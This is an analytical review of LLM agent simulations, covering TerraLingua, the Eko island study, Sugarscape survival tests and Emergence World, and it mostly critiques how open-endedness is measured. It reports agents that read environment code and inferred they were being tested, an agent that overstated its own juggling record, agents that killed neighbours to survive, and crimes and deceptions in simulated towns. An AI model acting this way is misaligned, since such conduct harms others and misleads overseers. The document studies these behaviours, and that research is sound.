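The grid has 50 by 50 squares and wraps around at the edges. Each run begins with 20 agents, which have 50 units of energy each and at most 100 steps to live. Agents lose one unit per step, gain energy by walking onto food, and die when their energy or time runs out. An agent can use 50 units to reproduce without a partner. Its child inherits its personality with random changes. The personality is a set of numbers for traits such as honesty and dominance.

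DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model, makes every agent's decisions. At each step it receives a description of the agent's surroundings, any messages from neighbours and a short note the agent wrote to itself at the previous step. It then picks one action, such as moving, stealing energy or creating an artifact, and can also send a message.

In TerraLingua, an artifact is a named text of up to 500 tokens that lies on a square. Any agent on that square can read it, edit it, destroy it or carry it away. Its creator decides how long it lasts. A permanent artifact takes no more to make than one that lasts a single step, so an artifact's age is not evidence that anyone finds it useful.

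Under the standard instructions, each agent has no set goal and may explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else it likes.

### Eight versions of the world

The researchers ran each of eight versions of TerraLingua five times. A run ended after 3,000 steps or when the last agent died. Dashes mark averages that the researchers plotted but did not give as numbers.

| Condition | What is different | Average run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
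|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce food in a few places, one step of history, standard instructions | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| No personality | Agents have no traits | – | – |
| No motivation | Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | Instructions urge agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Artifact cost | Each artifact uses 10 units of energy | – | – |
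| Inert | Agents can create artifacts but never see them afterwards | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food everywhere, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |

The creative condition produced the most artifacts per agent, and its populations died out soonest. They barely outlived the founders, none of whom could survive past step 100. The agents spent their time writing and rewriting, and hardly foraged or reproduced.

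The standard instructions also had a large effect, even though they set no goal. Agents made less than half as many artifacts without the paragraph telling them they were free to choose. Much of the apparently spontaneous culture in the core condition therefore depends on that encouragement.

Five runs are very few when a population can either collapse early or survive to the limit. One run that reaches step 3,000 instead of ending at step 100 raises a condition's average by 580 steps, the entire gap between Inert and Core. The creative result is much more reliable, because an average of 108 steps rules out even one long run.

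### How the observer scores a text

After each run, a separate language-model observer called the AI Anthropologist reads the logs. It takes no part in the world, so the agents cannot see its scores and adjust their behaviour to them. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score novelty and label behaviour, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to trace ancestry.

Sonnet scores novelty step by step through the run. At each step, it receives all earlier artifacts with their scores, along with the new ones, and gives each new artifact a score from 0 to 5. A text that repeats an existing theme gets 0, even if it is worded differently, and one with no meaningful overlap with earlier artifacts gets 5. Sonnet does this five times, and the researchers average the scores and count anything above 4.2 as highly novel.

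To trace descent, Haiku examines each time an agent created or edited an artifact. It reads the text, the agent's reasoning, what the agent could see and what it remembered. It then picks, from a list of candidates, the earlier artifacts that the agent reused, extended or took inspiration from, and rates its confidence in each link from 0 to 1. The researchers keep links rated at least 0.7. An artifact's depth is the length of the longest chain of links leading back to an artifact without ancestors. If a food map inspired a survival guide and an agent later extended the guide, the extended guide has a depth of two.

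Complexity requires no judge. The researchers calculate four properties of each text, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and combine them:

- Compressed size is the number of bytes left after compression, minus 24 for the fixed overhead of the file format.
- Lexical sophistication is the average rarity of the words, compared with English Wikipedia.
- Surprisal is how improbable an old language model, GPT-2, finds the text. For a text of T tokens it is −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability that GPT-2 gave to token t after reading the ones before it.
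- Syntactic depth is the average number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence, so nested clauses raise it.

### Greetings, long chains and random letters

One run's first artifact, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 for novelty. A sign marking an area as its author's territory scored 4.8. An "energy sharing hub" described as transferring ten units to its users scored 4, although TerraLingua artifacts are only text and cannot transfer anything. Sonnet compares new artifacts only with those from earlier steps, so if ten agents all wrote greetings at step 0, every greeting could score 5.

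These scores follow the rules, since nobody in that world had written a greeting before. But a greeting is about the least surprising thing a language model could write. The researchers could correct for this by adding artifacts from other runs to the list of earlier texts. Then only something that no other population had written would score highly.

When tracing ancestry, small errors matter more in long chains. If each link has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 175 links has only a 17% chance of containing no mistake. A missed link can make a lineage look too shallow, while a single false link can make it look far too deep by joining two separate chains.

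A deep chain may also contain little development. Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a run in which rival factions captured and recaptured an artifact called alliance_marker 31 times, each overwriting the other's claim. If Haiku linked every version to the one before, these overwrites alone would add about 31 to the depth.

Like compressed size alone, the combined complexity score rewards noise, since random letters would score poorly only on grammar. Words that don't appear in Wikipedia count as maximally rare, so an agent can raise the score by mentioning a neighbour with an odd name. Longer texts also tend to leave more bytes after compression. These problems don't matter much while agents write ordinary English, but they make small differences between conditions hard to interpret.

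Sonnet, the observer, must quote the log when it labels behaviour, and a second pass checks each label against the evidence. Averaging five novelty scores removes some random variation. These precautions would not catch a mistake that Sonnet makes every time. The researchers also compared the observer's analyses with human assessments, but they report no figure for the agreement in their results section. Bhushan and colleagues' best judge agreed only imperfectly with people, and there is no strong reason to assume that Sonnet does better on manifestos and food maps. Human ratings of both novelty and ancestry for a few hundred artifacts would make the results much easier to trust.

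### Where the scores disagree

The last column of this table divides the deepest lineage by the average length of a run.

| Condition | Highly novel artifacts | Deepest lineage, average of five runs | Complexity | Depth per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 | 10 |
| Long memory | – | 200 | – | 26 |
| No motivation | – | 152 | – | 10 |
| Creative | 0.19% | – | 0.73 | – |
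| Artifact cost | 0.98% | – | 0.60 | – |
| Inert | 0.12% | 51 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Abundance | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 | 24 |

Abundance had five times Core's share of highly novel artifacts, but its deepest lineages were just over half as long as Core's. The researchers conclude that agents with plenty of food produced new things but rarely built on earlier ones, and that much of their novelty was noise.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the abundant populations died out in a quarter of the time. Their lineages deepened more than twice as fast as Core's per 100 steps, so they might have overtaken Core if they had survived.

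Abundance also gave agents both more food and a longer history than Core, so it is fairer to compare it with Long memory, where agents had an equally long history but scarce food. Lineages in those two conditions deepened at almost the same rate, 24 and 26 per 100 steps, so extra food probably made little difference to how readily agents built on earlier work. A longer history seems to have mattered more, although some of that effect may come from the measurement. Haiku infers ancestry partly from what an agent remembers, and a 20-step history contains more possible ancestors.

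The length of a run can also distort the novelty figures. Suppose a population writes five highly novel artifacts early on and then no more. Its share of highly novel artifacts is 1% if it dies out after 500 artifacts, but 0.2% if it survives to write 2,500, even though it was equally inventive in both cases. The real shares for Abundance and Core are close to these. Run length cannot fully explain the differences in share, however, because the creative runs were the shortest of all and had a share of only 0.19%.

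The 0.19% figure seems too low. Twenty founders making 9.6 artifacts each would produce about 960 over five runs, and 0.19% of that is about two. There should be at least five, because the first artifact in each run has nothing to repeat. The percentages may therefore also count edited versions. Either way, shares this small can depend on a handful of texts.

The measures still rank the conditions differently. Among the averages the researchers report, Inert has the longest runs, Creative has the most artifacts per agent and the most complex texts, Abundance has the largest share of highly novel artifacts, and Long memory has the deepest lineages. Core, which the researchers consider the most open-ended condition, comes first on none of these, so using any one of them as the only score would have put another condition first.

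### When nobody could read

The inert condition is the closest the experiment has to a control. Its agents could still write artifacts, but no agent, not even the one that wrote them, could see them afterwards. Haiku still found lineages with an average maximum depth of 51.

Some of those links may be genuine, since agents could describe their artifacts in messages or mention them in their notes to themselves. Others must be cases where the same language model wrote similar text in similar circumstances, which Haiku wrongly labeled as inheritance. A depth of 51 is therefore a rough estimate of how much ancestry the method finds when agents cannot read earlier texts. Core reached a far greater depth of 175, even though its runs were shorter on average, which is the best evidence in the study that agents built on what they read.

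The inert world blocks inheritance but leaves selection in place, so it is not a neutral shadow. It does control for the model's own tendencies, which a neutral shadow would not. If an agent would have written an energy-sharing plan anyway, its counterpart in the inert world can write one too.

Other differences between Inert and Core could affect the depth of lineages, though. Inert agents had less to read at each step, which the researchers think may be why their populations lasted longer. They also wrote fewer artifacts each than Core's agents and stole energy from one another far more often.

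A better control would show agents the same amount of text from a different run. They could imitate its style, but it would contain no information about their own world. If their lineages were as deep as Core's, the observer would be measuring imitation rather than the growth of local knowledge.

### Tall and wide culture

In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg and colleagues distinguish two patterns that help interpret these results. Wide evolution adds new traditions that do not depend on one another. Tall evolution extends a single tradition in steps, each of which requires the one before.

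Their example is fishing. One group hits fish with rocks and another hits them with sticks. Neither method depends on the other, so together they show width. The second group then sharpens its sticks, lengthens them into spears, adds stone tips and finally invents a spear-thrower. This sequence shows height, because nobody would invent a spear-thrower before having spears. A useful test is whether the developments could have appeared in any order, which is true of width but not of height.

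The share of highly novel artifacts is a rough measure of width, and depth is a rough measure of height. The evidence does not support describing Abundance as simply wide and Core as simply tall, because Abundance's lineages deepened faster while they lasted. Counting the artifacts that had descendants but no ancestors would measure width more directly.

Depth is also not quite the same as height. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family of agents that wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations, after the lab let the public add agents to a shared world. The habit of writing poems clearly passed from parents to children, so the poems could form a very deep lineage. But a haiku does not have to come before a sonnet, and one could probably shuffle most of the poems without anyone noticing. The poems look like a wide body of work within one long-lived tradition.

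Borg and colleagues also discuss a theory about apes that applies well to language models. Its proponents argue that much of what looks like inherited ape culture consists of "latent solutions", behaviours that any able-bodied ape could work out alone. Seeing another ape with a tool may prompt an ape to try using one, but each ape reinvents the technique.

A language model has an enormous stock of latent solutions. At step 30, an agent in TerraLingua created a "collaboration wiki" with a welcome message and instructions for contributors. The model could have produced a wiki without seeing any earlier artifacts. Even a long survival guide at the end of a deep lineage might be something the first agent could have written on request. To test this, an experimenter could ask a fresh agent for the same kind of text without showing it the earlier artifacts. If the result was just as good, the lineage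 was not deep in any important sense.

Maps and path markers are better candidates because they record facts about a particular grid that no model could have known beforehand. In one core run, an agent left markers to find its way, and others later used them to find food. However, these records can easily become wrong. Agents see positions relative to themselves, so "(0, 6)" means six squares north of whoever is reading, and a note becomes wrong once an agent carries it away from the square where it was written. Notes about food also go out of date when an agent eats the food or it spoils.

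Culture can accumulate without improving. Borg and colleagues leave improvement out of their definition of cumulative culture so that harmful traditions count too. Cognizant reports an example from a TerraLingua run that began with a vague warning about unknown dangers. Agents repeated and strengthened the warning until, at step 35, an artifact read "URGENT: ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL". They gave one another energy to help spread the warning, collected less and less food, and starved even though food was plentiful.

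### Requiring all four together

TerraLingua argues that evidence of open-endedness must include persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity as well as novelty. It concludes that its agent society shows all four together, especially in the core condition.

The criterion is sensible because a system could do well on novelty alone by producing unrelated noise, or on descent alone by copying. In the public world, one "creed" included an instruction for every reader to copy it into every artifact they made, and Cognizant found it in 587 artifacts by 128 agents. Those copies would look impressive as a record of persistence and descent, but they should score low on novelty. MODES also keeps its measures separate, but it does not require a system to do well on all of them at once.

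The claim that TerraLingua passes is much less secure, because the researchers do not say how much of each property is enough. Core's share of highly novel artifacts was only 0.09 percentage points above Inert's, and its complexity score was 0.68 against Inert's 0.60. The researchers also report that complexity in the conditions with reuse either grew or levelled off over time. They did not test whether complexity that had levelled off would rise again in a larger world.

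Persistence is the least developed part of the criterion. The researchers measured how long populations survived, but a population can survive while all its texts go unread. A better measure could use the logs, which record who read each artifact. On average, an artifact reached about 41% of the agents in its community and 6% of those outside. Counting an artifact's readers over time would resemble Bedau and Packard's counters on genes, and would not credit texts merely for having an unlimited lifespan.

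Even a system that clearly met all four requirements might not be getting better at anything. Cognizant planted a satirical scripture in the public world, with six commandments about getting language models to rank a text highly. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A hostile faction then destroyed 98.6% of them. Before the purge, the scripture had lasted for generations, descended from a known ancestor and grown more elaborate. At least some of its offshoots were probably novel too, such as a sect that believed appeals to mercy improved a text's ranking. None of this helped an agent find food. The public world has no control runs, and the lab chose the story because it was striking, but one example is enough to show that the criterion would admit this kind of growth.

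Detecting capability growth would require another experiment. One could collect a population's artifacts at step 100 and again at step 1,500, then give each collection to new agents on the same kind of grid with the usual 50 units of energy. A third group would start with the same energy but no artifacts. If the agents with the later collection lived longer or gathered more food than the others, the population would have accumulated something useful. The existing results give little reason to expect a large benefit, since the populations that could read nothing lasted longest. However, a single run could account for their lead over Core.

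The artifact scores would also miss resource accumulation. If an agent stole energy from its neighbours all its life and wrote nothing, none of the scores would reflect the theft, even though the logs record every unit of energy it took.

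## Eko, an agent left on an island without a task

On their simulated island, Cloos and colleagues gave the same goals to agents with notes from thirty hours there and to agents without notes. TerraLingua has no test of this kind.

### A small model that kept writing calculators

A year earlier, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent choose its own tasks on a computer. It ran on Qwen3-4B, an open model with only about four billion parameters, and could read and write files in the folder containing its source code. In each run it proposed a task, wrote code to carry it out and chose what to save for later. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious and explore.

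The agent solved its own tasks very well and reliably followed long instructions that involved several files. When a user asked it to predict the next question, it found the list of questions in the source code and answered correctly. But it gave up early on vague requests, and it did not realize that the code it was reading was its own.

Eko's choice of tasks was much less impressive. Over many runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. Eko looked through its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same ones.

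Some of the repetition came from poor record keeping. If the agent forgot to note that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, it often proposed the same task again in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. A count of distinct tasks would therefore have partly measured how well the agent kept records. Nachkov and colleagues described the behaviour in words and did not calculate a score.

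### Thirty hours alone

Cloos and colleagues call each of their agents Eko. The thirteen main agents used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Eko receives a text description of every object's position, size and orientation, but no images. It has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Under a hidden rule of the island, a hard enough impact of the rock creates up to eight new cubes.

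Every hour, a program restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's conversation. The agent kept only a folder containing a log of events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. Cloos and colleagues added the resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

The resets also make the results easier to interpret, because any lasting improvement had to be in the agent's files. A factory in Factorio keeps growing, but on the island, an agent that had made a hundred cubes was back to twelve an hour later.

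The agents had no access to the internet or to the island's code. In early trials without these restrictions, some agents read the code, so they could have known about the rock without discovering it. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing.

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, the island's highest point. The first arrived in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. The Spire is too high to jump onto from the platform below, so five used the rock as a step and three stacked cubes against it. Some agents also rested, replying with a single full stop each time they were prompted to continue.

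Throwing in mid-jump, the discovery that surprised the designers, took careful testing. In hour 6, agent 1 threw a cube straight up during a jump. The cube reached a height of about 32 units, six more than the agent had predicted. A cube thrown from the ground reached just under 20. The agent suspected that the cube had picked up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, even though it starts higher. The agent tried this, and the cube reached only 16 units.

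The island's code confirms the explanation:

velocity of the object = s × d + 6 × u + 0.35 × v

Here s is the chosen speed, up to 10, d is the direction of the throw, u is straight up and v is the agent's velocity. GPT-5.5 wrote this code for the designers and added the last term, which their instructions had not mentioned. The idea is ordinary physics and was not new to Claude, but an agent could find out whether this island followed it only by trying. Six of the thirteen agents did so, between hour 5 and hour 23.

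### Twenty-five labels

To compare how the runs unfolded, Cloos and colleagues used a catalog of 25 activity labels.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Building | tower, tower of at least ten blocks, stairs, pyramid, structure, other |
| Ground patterns | drawing, mandala, constellation, spiral, letter, other |
| Sport | basketball, bowling, ring tossing, juggling, other |
| Climbing | the Spire, the Peak (another high point), other |
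| Experiments | jumping while moving, throwing in mid-jump, placing in mid-jump, breaking the rock, other |

Claude Opus 4.7 read each hour's transcript, divided it into stretches of at least five minutes and gave each stretch one label. Resting, editing files and service outages had their own categories and did not count as activities. The running count goes up by one the first time a label appears in a run, much as Voyager's does with each new item.

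The count can never exceed 25, the limit on diversity that Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. Agent 12, the one that never climbed, laid out a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a shape that was not on it. Together, the figures could add at most six labels. Agent 1 began with simple throwing and catching and, by hour 28, had a cube, the rock and the ring in the air at once, but all of this could count as juggling. An agent can therefore invent a lot while its curve stays flat. The five-minute minimum also leaves out brief activities, including techniques that take only seconds.

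In a second analysis, Claude read each agent's memory files at the end of the run and marked which activities on a list the agent had recorded. Claude could also add activities that weren't on the list. This analysis relies on the agents' own accounts, which are sometimes wrong. For example, agent 10 built a monument to its success at juggling two cubes and later logged fifty perfect cycles, which had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. In nearly all the "catches", the agent had grabbed the cube back just after releasing it. The agent noticed the problem itself, withdrew the record and then managed ten real cycles in 31 seconds.

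The agents' positions show that the eight agents that recorded reaching the Spire had been there, and that the only agent that had not recorded how to jump onto platforms never stood on one.

### Other models

Cloos and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other models and plotted the average running count for each. They describe the differences in words without listing the values. The thirteen runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the thirteen with Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted only ten hours, so their curves can be compared with the others only up to that point.

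| Agents | Runs | Range of activities recorded in memory | Episodes of play per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | wide | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without the curiosity file | 5 | no clear difference | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | much narrower | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | much narrower | 22 |

Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a ground pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents wrote less in their memory files, so an analysis of those files could underestimate what they did. But their transcripts show that they did spend more of their time resting or tidying files and less acting on the island.

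The last column comes from a separate search for play, in which a language model named each episode in its own words. Because the model didn't choose from a fixed list, the column provides some support for the other findings, although it depends on where the model ended one episode and began the next. The comparisons also changed both the model and the software it ran in, since GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi in its own coding assistant. The difference in range is probably real, but part of it may come from the software.

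Cloos and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 rate the Claude agents' play over the first ten hours on four features: invented rules, activities repeated with variations, make-believe, and goals that the agent changed or dropped freely. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each. The scores are sums over all episodes, so an agent can score higher just by doing more. They also do not measure whether playing made an agent more capable.

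### Is "be curious" a goal?

Cloos told Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, that the team wanted as few constraints as possible. Even so, a file in the main agents' workspace described them as curious and easily bored.

This is a goal in a weak sense. It has no end point and doesn't favour climbing over drawing, but an agent that stood still for thirty hours would be ignoring it. Telling an agent that it is easily bored also more or less tells it to keep changing activities. The running count of different activities then partly measures obedience, as Voyager's item count did when Voyager was prompted to make diverse discoveries.

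The five agents without the file are therefore the best evidence of what Claude Opus 4.7 does when nobody asks for variety. Their shortened prompt contained only the location of their workspace and how to reach the island. Their range of activities was not clearly different from the main agents', so the file was probably not the main cause of the variety. But with only five agents and a coarse catalog, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

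These agents still had some encouragement. Their memory files contained instructions to record techniques, test hypotheses and correct mistaken beliefs, and the agents received automatic prompts to continue and do whatever they wanted. Removing these instructions and prompts as well would be useful, although an agent that can stop may not leave much to score.

The effect of encouragement seems to depend on the system. Nachkov and colleagues' small model did not explore without it, and TerraLingua's agents made far fewer artifacts without it. Experimenters should therefore run this comparison in each new system rather than assume that the island result applies.

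### Newcomers against experienced agents

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen main agents four goals. They gave the same goals to thirteen newcomers that used the same model and software but had empty memory files. Each attempt lasted one hour on a fresh copy of the island.

| Goal | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
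| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire as fast as possible without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | similar, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | similar, and every agent reached at least 5 |

The twelve original cubes are enough for two five-block towers, so an agent that builds a third must have discovered that the rock creates cubes. If experience made no difference, a random division of the 26 agents would give the experienced group a lead of at least eight to two only about 2% of the time. The failures at throwing are weaker evidence on their own, since the same calculation gives about 11% if seven newcomers failed. Together with the threefold difference in objects on the Spire, these results are good evidence that the experienced agents could do more.

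The newcomers could also learn during the test. One of them built two towers and wrote down that two was the maximum. After being prompted to continue, it explored, fetched the rock, noticed that a new cube had appeared, and went on to build five towers. The test therefore compares 31 hours of experience with one hour, and an ability that takes only a few minutes to acquire would not show up as a difference between the groups. That may be why the two groups did about equally well at building a tall column.

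This design measures capability growth better than the running count does, mainly because the newcomers show what the model could already do. Under the running count, an agent that sets up a bowling game gains a label even though it learned about bowling in training. In the test, knowledge from training helps both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. The test also detects improvement within one activity, which the catalog misses. The scores come from the state of the island, such as how many towers are standing, so they don't depend on using a language model to judge what is new.

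### Deleting a technique from memory

Cloos and colleagues then edited the memory files of three agents to find out which notes made the difference. They removed every mention of one piece of knowledge and ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal.

When agent 2 lost its notes on breaking the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original cubes allow. Its other three scores did not change. This is very strong evidence that those notes let the agent build the extra towers. Dolson and colleagues similarly disabled single sites in Avida's genomes.

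Agent 1 lost its notes on how to throw while jumping. It then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from one minute. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable. A technique can therefore improve one score and lower another, so counting the techniques an agent knows is a poor substitute for testing it.

Agent 7 had a false belief in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders in its group, even though it knew how to make more cubes. After Cloos and colleagues deleted this belief, it built significantly taller columns.

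Agent 12's failure to climb also came from a mistake in its notes. It had recorded that a jump lifts it by only about two centimetres, marked this as verified and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. The memory file's instructions were to trust anything marked as verified. Agent 12 did not climb during the tests either.

The agents' memory files grew steadily because they rarely deleted anything, partly because the instructions forbade them to delete log entries. Agent 12 would have earned credit for its mistake under a count of notes. It would also have earned credit under a measure of persistence, since the false belief stayed in its file and kept affecting its behaviour.

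The three deletions show that notes can carry skills and errors, but not how common this is. Cloos and colleagues chose the agents and the notes, and they point out that the five repetitions retest the same memory, not five separate histories.

### The choice of tests

The agents decided how to spend their thirty hours, but the researchers chose the four goals used to test them, all of which involve stacking blocks or getting things onto the Spire. Agent 12 wrote a program that laid out a Christmas tree, with routes around the blocks it had already placed and a plan for failed placements. None of the goals tested that skill. Agent 12 might have done best in the group if one of them had been to draw a recognizable tree within an hour.

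Adding more tests would help, but no list could cover everything an agent might learn. The experimenter could partly remedy this by reading each agent's notes after the run and turning every ability the agent claims into a test, then giving all the tests to all the agents and to newcomers. The tests would still depend on how someone interprets the notes, but they would include abilities nobody had thought of beforehand.

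The test island also had the same layout as the one where the agents had lived. Agent 9's notes on the Spire contain a ten-step route with exact coordinates, which would be useless if the hills were somewhere else, though knowing that the rock creates cubes would still help. As in Factorio, testing on a different map would separate general techniques from memorized routes.

The study also had no group that was told to spend thirty hours practising the four goals or exploring to prepare for an unknown test. The results therefore show that undirected activity can teach an agent useful things, but not that it teaches more than assigned practice.

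### Growth stored in notes

All of the measured improvement was in text files. The model's weights never changed, so an experienced agent without its files would be the same as a new one. Its ability grew only if the notes count as part of the agent. If they are resources it starts with, the two groups started with different resources and the model itself did not improve. Cloos and colleagues count the whole system as the agent, which makes sense because anyone who uses the system gets both the model and its notes.

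The program gives the agent its entire knowledge file at the start of every session, so a file that keeps growing will eventually take up too much of the model's context. Cloos and colleagues mention keeping memory within bounds as an open problem. But text is easy to copy, so one agent's discovery about the rock could help any number of others, and pooling notes might expose errors like agent 12's.

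The comparison also covers only two points, zero and thirty hours, so it can't show whether the agents were still improving at the end or had learned nearly everything useful by hour 10. The team kept a copy of each agent's files from every hour, so somebody could run the same tests on copies from other hours, such as 5, 10 and 20. Each additional point would take 52 one-hour runs, one for each combination of thirteen agents and four goals. That seems affordable, since all the runs in the study cost an estimated $8,000 or so. The tests would show how ability grew over time, which neither the running count nor the size of the files can show.

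We can't learn much from the island about resource accumulation, because the hourly reset removed every extra cube. Eko also had little reason to collect cubes, since it didn't need food or money and could have ignored them for thirty hours and survived just as well.

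## Agents that must find resources to survive

Many artificial-life researchers build worlds in which, unlike on Eko's island, an agent that stands still eventually dies. They give each agent a supply of energy, deduct from it for what the agent does, and remove the agent when the supply runs out. Bedau and Packard's bugs lived under such rules, as do the agents in *TerraLingua* (2026). Agents in these worlds have no assigned task, but some actions are still better than others because they help the agent survive. Masumori and colleagues, who built OpenLife, take this idea from theories of life in which an organism's activity is good or bad depending on how it affects the organism's continued existence.

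The bookkeeping is simple:

balance = starting budget + income + gifts − spending

An agent with no income or gifts survives for a number of steps equal to its starting budget divided by its spending per step. An experimenter can use the same records to score an agent by how long it survived, how much it holds or how much it earned.

A budget affects language-model agents and bugs differently. The bugs didn't know they could starve, but those with poor tables of moves died, and the next generation inherited better tables. When a language-model agent dies, the model's weights stay the same, so its successors are no better at finding food unless they inherit its notes. The budget changes behaviour mainly because the agent reads about it, so the wording of the rules may matter as much as the rules themselves.

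### Eight models in a Sugarscape world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent gains 50 units of energy from an energy source and uses 2 to move, 1 to stay put or send a message, and 150 to have a child. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules, including that an agent without energy dies, but set no goal.

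When agents foraged alone, every model gathered two to three times as much energy if it received its surroundings as coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. The models and the world were the same in both cases, so the energy gathered partly measures how well the interface suits the model.

Masumori and Ikegami tested reproduction using only GPT-4o-mini, with plentiful food and no attacking or sharing. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. Most agents reproduced at around 150 units, the minimum required, but a substantial minority built up much more first. Masumori and Ikegami call the reproduction spontaneous. However, "reproduce" was one of only six actions listed for each agent at every step, so an agent choosing at random would also have had children when it had enough units.

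They then allowed every action, capped the population at 60 and ran the world for 1,000 steps. Agents using GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Agents using GPT-4.1-mini shared little and often tried to reproduce, but once they had plenty of energy and the cap prevented more births, they mostly stayed where they were.

Two harsher tests produced the study's best-known results. In one, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent could give it up to 20 more, but it would then die anyway. In the other test, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, along with a warning that the poison in its way would soon kill it.

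| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

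When the path was safe, GPT-4o-mini obeyed half the time and every other model always did.

The table is poor evidence for Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that training on human text gives models a survival instinct. If one drive caused both behaviours, the models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison, but only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused to enter it. An agent might also avoid the poison because it doubts that it can deliver treasure after it dies. Larger models were not consistently more aggressive, contrary to the study's claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

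The experiment also seems to have had only six trials per condition, judging by its averages and standard deviations. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a player in a simulation game. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the aggression may have been genuine because it faded when the prompt described a game. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o acts out whatever kind of scene the prompt describes.

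Agents' plans for gathering resources can also differ from their actions. In a sample response in the study's appendix, an agent that had 343 units and could see ten energy sources planned to improve its "resource gathering patterns" but then chose to stay where it was.

### Crime and extinction in Emergence World

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* described a much richer simulation, Emergence World. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a town with more than 40 locations. Each town had ten agents, which could use more than 120 tools. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models.

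An agent constantly loses energy and needs credits to recharge. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at regular meetings, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

Akkil and colleagues used eleven groups of measures:

- survival and new agents
- crimes
- votes
- places visited
- tools used
- public writing
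- relationships
- the distribution and circulation of credits
- additions to the town's constitution
- dishonesty and other "soft" violations
- new tools made by agents

The table shows some of the results. The crime totals come from the company's own post, also by Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
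| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Grok's agents all died in about four days and GPT-5-mini's within seven. These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that other runs followed the same broad pattern with different numbers. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, which doesn't match its other figures.

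The agents' crimes had little to do with survival, although Live Science's headline suggests that they turned to crime to survive. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes and all lived, while GPT-5-mini's committed almost none and died because they failed to do what survival required. Theft was the only crime that brought in credits, and it accounts for 24 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town. The rest were acts such as punching and arson.

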